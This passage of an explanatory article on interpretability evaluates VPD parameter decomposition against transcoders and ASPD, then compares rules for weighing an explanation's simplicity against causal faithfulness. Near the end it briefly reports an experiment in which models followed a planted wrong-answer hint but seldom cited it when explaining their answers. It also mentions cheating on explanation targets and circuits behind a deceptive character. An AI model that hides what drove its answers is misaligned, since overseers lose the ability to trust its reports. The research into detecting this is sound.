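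A second check for splitting is less convincing. The researchers compared runs of different sizes and measured the share of parts in the smaller run that closely resembled more than one part in the larger. This share was 2.7 per cent for VPD and 57 per cent for one kind of transcoder. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. But even when two VPD runs differed only in their random seed, the best match for a part's write direction averaged 0.48. VPD's share may therefore be low partly because its parts seldom match anything in another run.

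The parts also vary between seeds, which is a concern in itself. When the comparison includes both the direction a part reads and the direction it writes, the average best match is 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. Transcoders with their usual training reach 0.61 or 0.81, depending on the type, on their own version of the measure. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions. The many valid explanations of the small XOR networks showed that this is possible, but it means that a claim about a particular part may not hold in a second run.

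### A loss of 2.72 or 3.02

The decomposed model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. About 28 million of these parameters are in the 24 matrices that VPD split, and the rest convert tokens to and from activations. VPD could use up to 38,912 parts and used 9,972. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 parts (2.1 per cent) at each position.

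Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the parts predict real text using cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual next token. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The decomposed model's loss depends on how much of the unneeded parts the test leaves in.

| What the test keeps | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
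| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random amounts of the unneeded parts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with a score above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part in proportion to its score | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

For each loss, the last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it had the same loss. A loss of 3.02 corresponds to 8 per cent, so the decomposed model predicts text no better than the original did after 8 per cent of its training.

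The two columns make the same results look very different. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 is 11 per cent, and it lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token from 6.7 to 4.9 per cent. Even a modest rise like this can wipe out nearly all of the later learning, because a model learns most of the easy patterns early in training and makes small improvements after that. The second column is therefore more informative if the aim is to explain the abilities that the model acquired late.

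The short explanation keeps only the needed parts and recovers between 8 and 12 per cent. The row with 82 per cent uses every part at once, which only checks that the parts add up to nearly the original weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they could easily have improved those figures by training the needed parts alone to match the original output. The reconstruction would then have been almost perfect, but such a score is open to the lookup trick. They also compare their results with an earlier GPT-4 result, in which replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 10 per cent. VPD replaced the computation of every layer, which is harder. However, the comparison assumes that both models used their training computation about equally well.

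### Transcoders under matched training

The main comparison is with transcoders. A transcoder is trained to replace an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, using only a few active features from a large dictionary. A cross-layer transcoder does the same but lets each feature contribute to the outputs of several layers.

A transcoder that replaces a layer may match its outputs but compute them differently. Olah (2025) compares this to sorting a list, which different algorithms can do with the same result. VPD leaves less room for a different algorithm because its parts are pieces of the original matrices, and their outputs pass through the original model's non-linear steps.

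When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder did with the same number of active items. This held whether they counted these per module, per MLP output or by the number of weights involved.

But VPD is trained to match the model's final output, which is close to what the comparison measures, while transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's output. The researchers therefore trained a second set of transcoders to match the final output, and VPD no longer did better. With 16 active features per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

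A further check complicates the result. When transcoders replace all the layers, a later transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. If each transcoder copies its layer faithfully, the choice should make little difference.

| Method | Rise in loss, input as in training | Rise in loss, the other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
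| Per-layer transcoders trained on the original activations | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders had learned to compensate for one pattern of errors, and they failed when the pattern changed. Transcoders trained one layer at a time did better, but inserting all four together still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99. VPD's advantage is therefore stability under changed conditions rather than a better trade-off between brevity and accuracy.

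Even this advantage may come partly from the training. VPD is trained with random subsets of its matrices replaced throughout, so its training covers conditions like those in both columns, while each transcoder's training covers only one. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the two would be a fairer comparison.

### From 20 steps of attack to 320

The most demanding check is a longer search for harmful ablations. During training, the search makes three adjustments on each batch and continues from there on the next. For the evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues restarted the search and ran it longer on a batch of 128 texts. The search could alter only what the importance scores allowed, so any damage came from parts that VPD had marked as at least partly unnecessary.

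| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, so if it gave every token the same probability, its divergence from the original would be at most 10.8 (with the original's distribution first, as in the training penalty). After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore far worse than one that assigns uniform probabilities. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to attacks of this length.

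They argue, however, that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. If a network stores more circuits than it has neurons, the circuits overlap, and each idle circuit adds a little noise to the ones in use. Most of this noise cancels, as it did in the small transformer that finds a maximum, but an attacker can remove every idle circuit with a negative contribution so that the rest no longer cancel. With 100 idle circuits that each add 0.1 or −0.1 at random, this raises the total noise from a typical size of about 1 to about 5. The output changes, although the network was not using any of these circuits in the ordinary sense. If complete robustness were required, all 100 would count as needed, and the explanation would no longer be short.

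The researchers limited such attacks in the evaluation by making the search use the same values of *r* for every text in the batch. Noise differs from text to text, so a combination that exploits it in one text should do little harm in others. A combination that does harm in many texts points to a systematic fault.

This precaution weakens their defence of the high figures. The attack that reached 40.2 used the same settings across 128 texts, so noise in individual texts can't easily explain the result. But it had tens of thousands of values to adjust, so it may still have fitted that batch closely. Testing the same settings on new texts would show how much of the damage is systematic. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that substantially better robustness is possible.

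They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough, and suggest looking at the ablations someone would want to make. If an engineer removes the parts that a model needs only for biology, for example, the edited model should behave as before on everything else. The engineer can accept a faulty combination if nobody is likely to choose it or if it affects only a few inputs. On this view, a short explanation that leaves out the idle circuits is mostly faithful, and its brevity justifies the rare failures. The standard is reasonable, but one can apply it only to a particular use, and the divergence after a given number of steps doesn't show whether the decomposition meets it.

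### Editing one part

Several parts of the model's weights are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. The researchers took one of these parts and replaced the direction it writes with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. The LoRA versions learned to predict "o" after the same characters and to leave other predictions alone. With 947 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. With only ten examples, it had fewer side effects on nearby text than the manual edit but more on text in general. The manual edit needed no training, which could be useful where examples are scarce. But they say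 they cherry-picked the task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the example shows that such an edit can work, but not that it typically would.

A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, used the published parts for targeted training. Performance improved when the project's author restricted training to the single part whose description mentioned only German. This is some evidence that the descriptions are useful to someone outside the team, although it is again a single case.

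VPD's parts also support a causal claim about attention that would be hard to state in terms of whole heads. Several heads in the model's second layer attend to the previous token. One part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix, both spread over several heads, together seem to produce this behaviour. Of the query parts that the researchers ablated, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution from the attention scores also greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly or moderately.

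### Short weights or short computations

Each part of an attention matrix consists of 1,536 numbers, and each part of an MLP matrix consists of 3,840. The 9,972 parts in use therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices, so the complete set of parts isn't clearly shorter than the weights it explains. VPD's saving comes at each position, where the 205 needed parts contain at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3 per cent of the original.

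The count of active parts also leaves out the information needed to identify which parts each token needs. Specifying 205 of 9,972 parts directly takes about 1,440 bits per token. The alternative is to send the network that computes the importance scores. Based on its published dimensions, that network has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to explain.

More fundamentally, Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a short list of the weights a model uses is only a proxy for what they want, a short description of its computation. The two differ because of the model's non-linear steps. A neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative may receive 3 from one part and −4 from another. Each contribution is simple, but the neuron's output depends on both, and removing the second part changes it from 0 to 3. There are 20,910 pairs among 205 parts, so a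 short list of parts could still require a very long description of their interactions. A preliminary investigation suggested that the interactions are simpler than they might have been, though the researchers call this far from definitive.

Their diagrams of how the parts work together have a similar gap. In the diagram for the prompt "the princess lost", one path carries information that the subject is female, another responds to the verb, and together they lead the model to predict "her". The diagram shows roughly how strongly each part influences the next, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone.

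The question of what to keep short comes up again when the researchers group parts from different matrices into larger components. They choose the grouping with the lowest total cost, where each use of a component costs

log₂(number of components) + α × (number of parts in the component).

The first term is the description length needed to name the component to someone who already has the whole list. The second is the length needed to describe its contents to someone who wants to understand a single input. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. With about 10,000 components and α at 10, the method merges two equally common parts if each is needed at least 60 per cent of the time when the other is. With α at 60, the threshold is 90 per cent. The same principle therefore gives different components for different readers. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they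 seldom used the groups because single parts were already fairly easy to interpret.

### Reactions and tests by others

In a forum post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. One reader objected that it relies on each part being needed at only a few tokens, whereas the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those behind a deceptive character, might be active almost everywhere. The reply cited the two parts for attending to the previous token, which the model needs at 97 and nearly 100 per cent of positions. VPD can therefore find a mechanism that is almost always active, but according to the reply it would have trouble separating several of them in the same layer, which was the reader's concern.

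VPD did poorly in an outside comparison on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, ASPD, on one matrix from each of three models. ASPD ties each part of the weights to a feature of the activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output. The first test gave a language model four examples on which a part is active and one from a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.20. The second test removed the parts that most affect a chosen feature and measured how well the damage was confined to that feature. A score of 1 means the result was no better than removing random parts.

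| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Odd one out, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Confined edits, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Confined edits, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's parts were about as hard to interpret as a random collection of examples, and ignoring low importance scores didn't help, though it had greatly improved the results in the original study. Cao and colleagues suggest that VPD learns poorly in deep models because its training signal comes from the final output and must pass back through all the later layers. Adding a training signal at the matrix itself raised the odd-one-out scores only slightly, to 0.25 and 0.24, so the distance from the output can't be the whole explanation.

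The test has limits. Its designers were promoting a rival method, ASPD, and VPD has several settings that need extensive tuning for each new model. They also split one matrix at a time, whereas the original study split all 24 together. The editing test measures changes in activation features, some of which may not affect the model's output. This suits ASPD, which learns from activations, better than VPD, which is designed to ignore anything that leaves the output unchanged.

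ASPD also drops the requirement that distinguishes VPD. Cao and colleagues left out the penalties for independent ablation after finding their effects mixed or harmful. Their training therefore checks only the parts that are switched on, not what happens if some of the others return, which is the test that the invented parts A, B and C failed. The higher scores show that ASPD's parts are easier to read and to edit selectively, but not that they would survive an attack like the one that broke VPD's parts.

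## Rules for weighing simplicity against causal faithfulness

Cao and colleagues' parts were easier to read than VPD's, but VPD's parts had to pass a stricter causal test. To decide which decomposition is better, a researcher needs a rule for weighing these advantages. Researchers have proposed measuring complexity and unfaithfulness in bits and adding them, choosing the shortest explanation that meets a minimum level of faithfulness, reporting the trade-off without choosing, and judging by a longer list of virtues.

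These rules can disagree, as in this invented example with two explanations, A and B, of the same network. The unexplained bits are the corrections a receiver would need to recover the network's outputs, first on 1,000 ordinary inputs and then on 1,000 interventions.

| Bits | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the explanation | 100 | 180 |
| Unexplained on ordinary inputs | 40 | 20 |
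| Unexplained under intervention | 400 | 60 |
| Sum, ordinary inputs | 140 | 200 |
| Sum, interventions | 500 | 240 |

### Adding the two costs

With the two-part code, A has the shorter total on ordinary inputs and B has the shorter total under intervention. If the outputs under intervention would take 500 bits to encode without an explanation, A's total of 500 bits saves nothing.

The result also depends on the number of tests, because the corrections grow with each test while the explanation stays the same length. With 4,000 ordinary inputs and the same error rates, A and B would tie at 260 bits, and with more inputs B would win. Under intervention, A would win if the researcher ran fewer than about 235 tests. When data are scarce and noisy, a larger sample reasonably justifies a more detailed hypothesis. But a researcher can run a network as often as the budget allows, so accuracy's weight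 in the sum depends on an arbitrary choice of sample size.

### Setting a ceiling on the error

Gauderis and colleagues start from the same sum but separate its two terms instead of minimising the total. They argue that they can do this because researchers already have an exact description of the network, so unlike in ordinary statistics, there is no noise in the data to guard against. They treat the choice of explanation as a problem in rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. The researcher fixes the largest acceptable error and then looks for the shortest explanation that stays within it.

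With a ceiling of 80 unexplained bits under intervention, only B qualifies. With the same ceiling on ordinary inputs, both qualify and A wins because it is shorter. The rule therefore specifies how to combine length and error, but the winner still depends on the test data. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme measures causal faithfulness only when the error is measured on data from interventions, because naturally occurring data captures only agreement on ordinary behaviour. Even then, the result depends on how severe the interventions are, as it did for Asiaee's digit networks.

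*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers declare which questions the explanation should answer and how much weight each gets, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. Citing A's 40 bits as evidence of causal faithfulness would be what the paper calls an estimand mismatch, which means measuring one quantity and making a claim about another.

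*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, also puts faithfulness first, calling it the "non-negotiable scientific requirement". It adds that an explanation must be legible to people and broad enough to transfer across examples.

A ceiling also has problems. An explanation of 110 bits that left 81 bits unexplained under intervention would fail, although it is 70 bits shorter than B and leaves only 21 more bits unexplained. A ceiling below 60 would reject both A and B, and a strict ceiling could easily reject real circuits too. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and they concede that thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding. The best available guide for choosing a ceiling is the explanation's intended use. An engineer who plans to delete part of a network can say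 how many wrong outputs would be acceptable afterwards and convert that number into a ceiling.

### Faithfulness part by part

Gauderis and colleagues apply the error ceiling to every part of the network that the explanation covers, because a ceiling on the final output alone would allow a lookup table. A reader must be able to reconstruct what each part does, to within a tolerance ε, from the explanation alone. Calling a part "a mathematical function" is true but fails this requirement, because nobody could reconstruct what the part does from that description.

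An explanation that gets every part of a network right is guaranteed to get the whole network right only when the tolerance for error in each part is zero. Suppose ten parts in a row each pass a signal on unchanged, but the reconstruction of each part multiplies it by 1.1. Each error is small, yet the final signal is about 2.6 times what it should be. The complete explanation therefore still needs to be tested, even after each part has been.

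### Compositional description length

Length is harder to define than error because it depends on who reads the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues propose a measure with three terms:

compositional description length = wiring + parts + interpretation.

The first two terms make up the representation complexity, the number of bits needed to state how the model's parts are connected and what each one computes. It depends only on the model and the chosen code. The third term, the interpretation complexity, is the number of bits needed to translate what the parts compute into terms a person understands. It grows with how far the parts are from the reader's concepts.

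The total is an upper limit on the length of the shortest statement of the explanation, because a sender could always transmit the divided model with instructions for interpreting it, and the receiver could work out the explanation from those.

Suppose B's 180 bits divide as in the first row below. A researcher then splits B's parts into simpler ones without changing what the model computes. Gauderis and colleagues call this split a compressive refinement if it lowers the representation complexity.

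| | Wiring | Parts | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B as it stands | 40 | 80 | 60 | 180 |
| Split into parts that are fairly easy to interpret | 55 | 35 | 75 | 165 |
| Split into parts that are hard to interpret | 55 | 35 | 100 | 190 |

Under the parsimony criterion, a refinement such as a split helps if and only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. Suppose two splits each save 30 bits of representation, but the first adds 15 bits of interpretation and the second adds 40. Only the first gives a shorter explanation. The comparison requires the same method of interpretation before and after the split.

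The criterion itself does little more than tally three terms. The interpretation term is the difficult one because it is subjective and researchers have studied it much less than the other two. Gauderis and colleagues prove that one can ignore this term if the code is "comonotonic", meaning that a decomposition with a shorter code is never harder to interpret. Every compressive refinement then meets the criterion. They suggest a code that gives short descriptions to sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical models. But showing that such a code is comonotonic would require already knowing which decompositions people find easier to understand.

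Two ideas support the hope that compression and understanding go together. One is a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi called explanatory optimism, roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The proofs don't assume it, but if it fails for a model, compressing that model with such a code won't make it clearer. The other is compositional sparsity. Deep networks can efficiently approximate functions that break down into simple pieces with a few inputs each, so Gauderis and colleagues expect the wiring diagram to grow at a manageable rate. Because that result is about what networks can approximate, it doesn't guarantee that a particular trained network has a wiring diagram short enough for anyone to read.

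The paper covers only how to divide a model into parts. It leaves describing those parts, and combining the method with causal inference, to later work. A refinement that passes the parsimony criterion on ordinary data is a shorter explanation, but it could still fail an interchange test.

### Leaving the choice open

A and B are both on the Pareto frontier for length and interventional error. A third explanation, C, takes 190 bits and leaves 70 bits unexplained under intervention. It is not on the frontier, because B is shorter and has less interventional error. But each added criterion makes explanations harder to eliminate. If the researcher also counts error on ordinary inputs, and C leaves only 10 bits unexplained there, C returns to the frontier.

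A frontier can also include explanations that no weighted sum of length and error would select. Suppose D takes 150 bits and leaves 300 unexplained under intervention. D beats A only if each unexplained bit counts for more than half a bit of length, and it beats B only if each counts for less than an eighth. No weight satisfies both conditions, but a ceiling of 300 unexplained bits would select D, which is the right choice for someone who can accept 300 but not 400.

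A frontier is the most informative of these options for a published comparison, because readers can apply ceilings that suit their own uses. It is less suitable as a target for automated research. Jason Gross argues in the AXRP interview that an AI system that writes explanations needs a target it can't satisfy by cheating. He proposes compact proofs, graded by their length and the tightness of their bounds. Someone still has to tell the system how to trade length against tightness.

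### A list of virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that length and error cover everything that makes an explanation good. Their explanatory virtues framework, in *Evaluating Explanations*, starts with four conditions for mechanistic explanations. An explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a continuous causal chain and make predictions that could turn out false. Only explanations that meet all four are then compared on their virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

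The virtues come from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

- The Bayesian virtues include accuracy on the known data, precise predictions, and the ability to account for several observations together.
- The virtues from Thomas Kuhn include consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation.
- David Deutsch adds that an explanation should be hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever happens.
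- The nomological tradition favours explanations that appeal to general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of entities, the description length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. These measures can rank explanations differently. For sparse autoencoders, counting active features gave a different ranking from counting bits.

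An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the score

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the known data. With logarithms in base 2, the first term is minus the number of unexplained bits. On ordinary inputs, A therefore scores −140 and B −200, which are the two-part sums with the sign reversed. The sum rule returns inside the list, but with a different role. It compares an explanation with slightly edited versions of itself instead of with its rivals, so A and B could both be hard to vary.

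If the interventions count as new data, B is far more fruitful than A but less simple. The framework has no weights for trading one virtue against the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say only to aim for the best point on the Pareto frontier. The causal condition might exclude A before the comparison starts, but it doesn't specify how many failed interventions are enough to exclude an explanation.

The framework gives more definite results for methods than for individual explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods on a three-level scale for how well they take each virtue into account.

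- Clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups, fails the causal condition.
- Sparse autoencoders meet the causal condition in part and are only moderately hard to vary. Some features hardly affect the network's output, so a researcher can adjust them freely, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason.
- Circuits do well on causal mechanism, but researchers usually study them one at a time, with no general laws about which circuits to expect.
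- Compact proofs get the best marks, partly because the method measures accuracy and simplicity directly. It evaluates explanations that other methods produce.

None of the four does well on unification, the ability to connect many different observations. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs, so the high rating for compact proofs is not independent. The ratings also don't help in choosing between A and B if both are circuits.

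Adding criteria such as simplicity may also rule out some explanations but still leave more than one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this objection, and simplicity did not single out one explanation of the small XOR networks.

### Checklists from 2026

Barez and colleagues call earlier discussions of this kind, including the virtues framework, "largely conceptual". Their survey proposes five dimensions with formulas for each:

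| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | share of inputs on which the parts have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases? | agreement between seeds |
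| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | performance lost when they are removed |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | improvement in their predictions of the model |

The last of the five dimensions replaces description length with a direct test of usefulness. Suppose people predict the network's answers correctly 60 per cent of the time without help, 75 per cent with explanation A and 70 per cent with explanation B. A then has a utility of 15 percentage points and B of 10. The test doesn't assume that explanations with fewer bits are easier to understand, but such studies are slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may not help anyone else.

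The survey recommends reporting all five results, along with failures and comparisons with simple baselines, which makes selective reporting harder. By its standard, a strong method does well on every dimension. It doesn't combine the results into one score, and it gives no rule for choosing between two methods when each is better on some dimensions.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a shorter list in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They want claims to be falsifiable, so that engineers can use them to fix known faults; reproducible, so that they can reveal faulty reasoning behind answers that look right; and predictive, so that engineers can anticipate failures. They rate sparse autoencoders, probes, attention maps and concept bottleneck models (which base their predictions on concepts labelled by experts), and find that none meets all three standards.

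One of their examples shows why simplicity can't replace such tests. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el", and a neuron seems to cause this. In the toy data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. Only "doctor" would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. At eight bits per character, "male" is 16 bits shorter, but that difference comes from English spelling and has no bearing on what the neuron does. Sentences about female doctors and men in other jobs could distinguish the two labels.

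Neither checklist specifies how good a score must be to count as evidence. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes comparing every positive result with a control that uses the same method but removes the specific thing the claim is about. The experiments added a hint naming a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain the answer, three of the four models tested mentioned the hint as a reason in at most 1.8 per cent of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the hint.

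In one model, a direction in the activations tracked the hint very closely, but most of the effect of editing it didn't depend on which answer the hint named. A direction that Eftekharizadeh fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect. Editing the original direction did have a larger effect than editing a random direction of matching geometry, which would usually count as good causal evidence. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that this use of the hint is "not established", because the model might use it through a route the experiment didn't test.

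The same control would make a ceiling on unexplained bits more meaningful. B explains 440 of the 500 bits under intervention, leaving 60 unexplained, which is within the ceiling of 80. If a version of B with shuffled labels explained 340 bits, that much of B's success would come from its general structure, and only the other 100 bits would support its specific claims about the network.

### Which length to count

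In a LessWrong post, Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers behind VPD, called questions about balancing length and fidelity "premature and beside the point" at the current stage. Bushnaq compared researchers studying GPT-4 to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla. The scholar needs to learn how a combustion engine works, not to have a blueprint of every plate and cable or to debate how detailed it should be. For language models, the equivalent would be a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write by hand, without training it.

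Some readers doubted that such a sketch exists. One suspected that any short account of a language model would be disappointing and that an illuminating one might be tremendously complex. Another asked how much performance the sketch could lose, over how wide a range of abilities, and how many lines of code it could have. Bushnaq may be right that finding the basic principles comes first, but once someone proposes a sketch, others will have to weigh its length against how much of the model it leaves out.

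In a different reply in the thread, a commenter accepted that shortening the blueprint is the wrong goal, but argued that Bushnaq was considering the wrong length. The commenter proposed starting with the full trace of running the network on every example in its training data, and said that understanding consists of compressing that trace. The commenter cited work on compact proofs by Gross and colleagues, who measure a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. On this view, a scholar who understood sparks and burning petrol could follow a frame-by-frame account of the moving car and would eventually accept that it can move. The remaining task would be to make the account short enough to grasp all at once.

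An explanation with a shorter description can have a longer trace. Suppose A's short rule takes 500 steps to apply to each input and B's longer rule takes 20. Over 1,000 inputs, A's trace has 500,000 steps and B's has 20,000. Measured by trace length, B is both shorter and more faithful under intervention, so A is no longer on the frontier and there is no trade-off between them. Bits of text are still the right measure for someone who has to store or transmit the explanation, but trace length better reflects the work of following it through case after case.

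Counting the trace doesn't fully answer Bushnaq, because a researcher could compress the trace of a car's movements considerably without forming the idea of an engine. But the two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests, since VPD is also meant to give a short description of the computation, not just a short list of weights.
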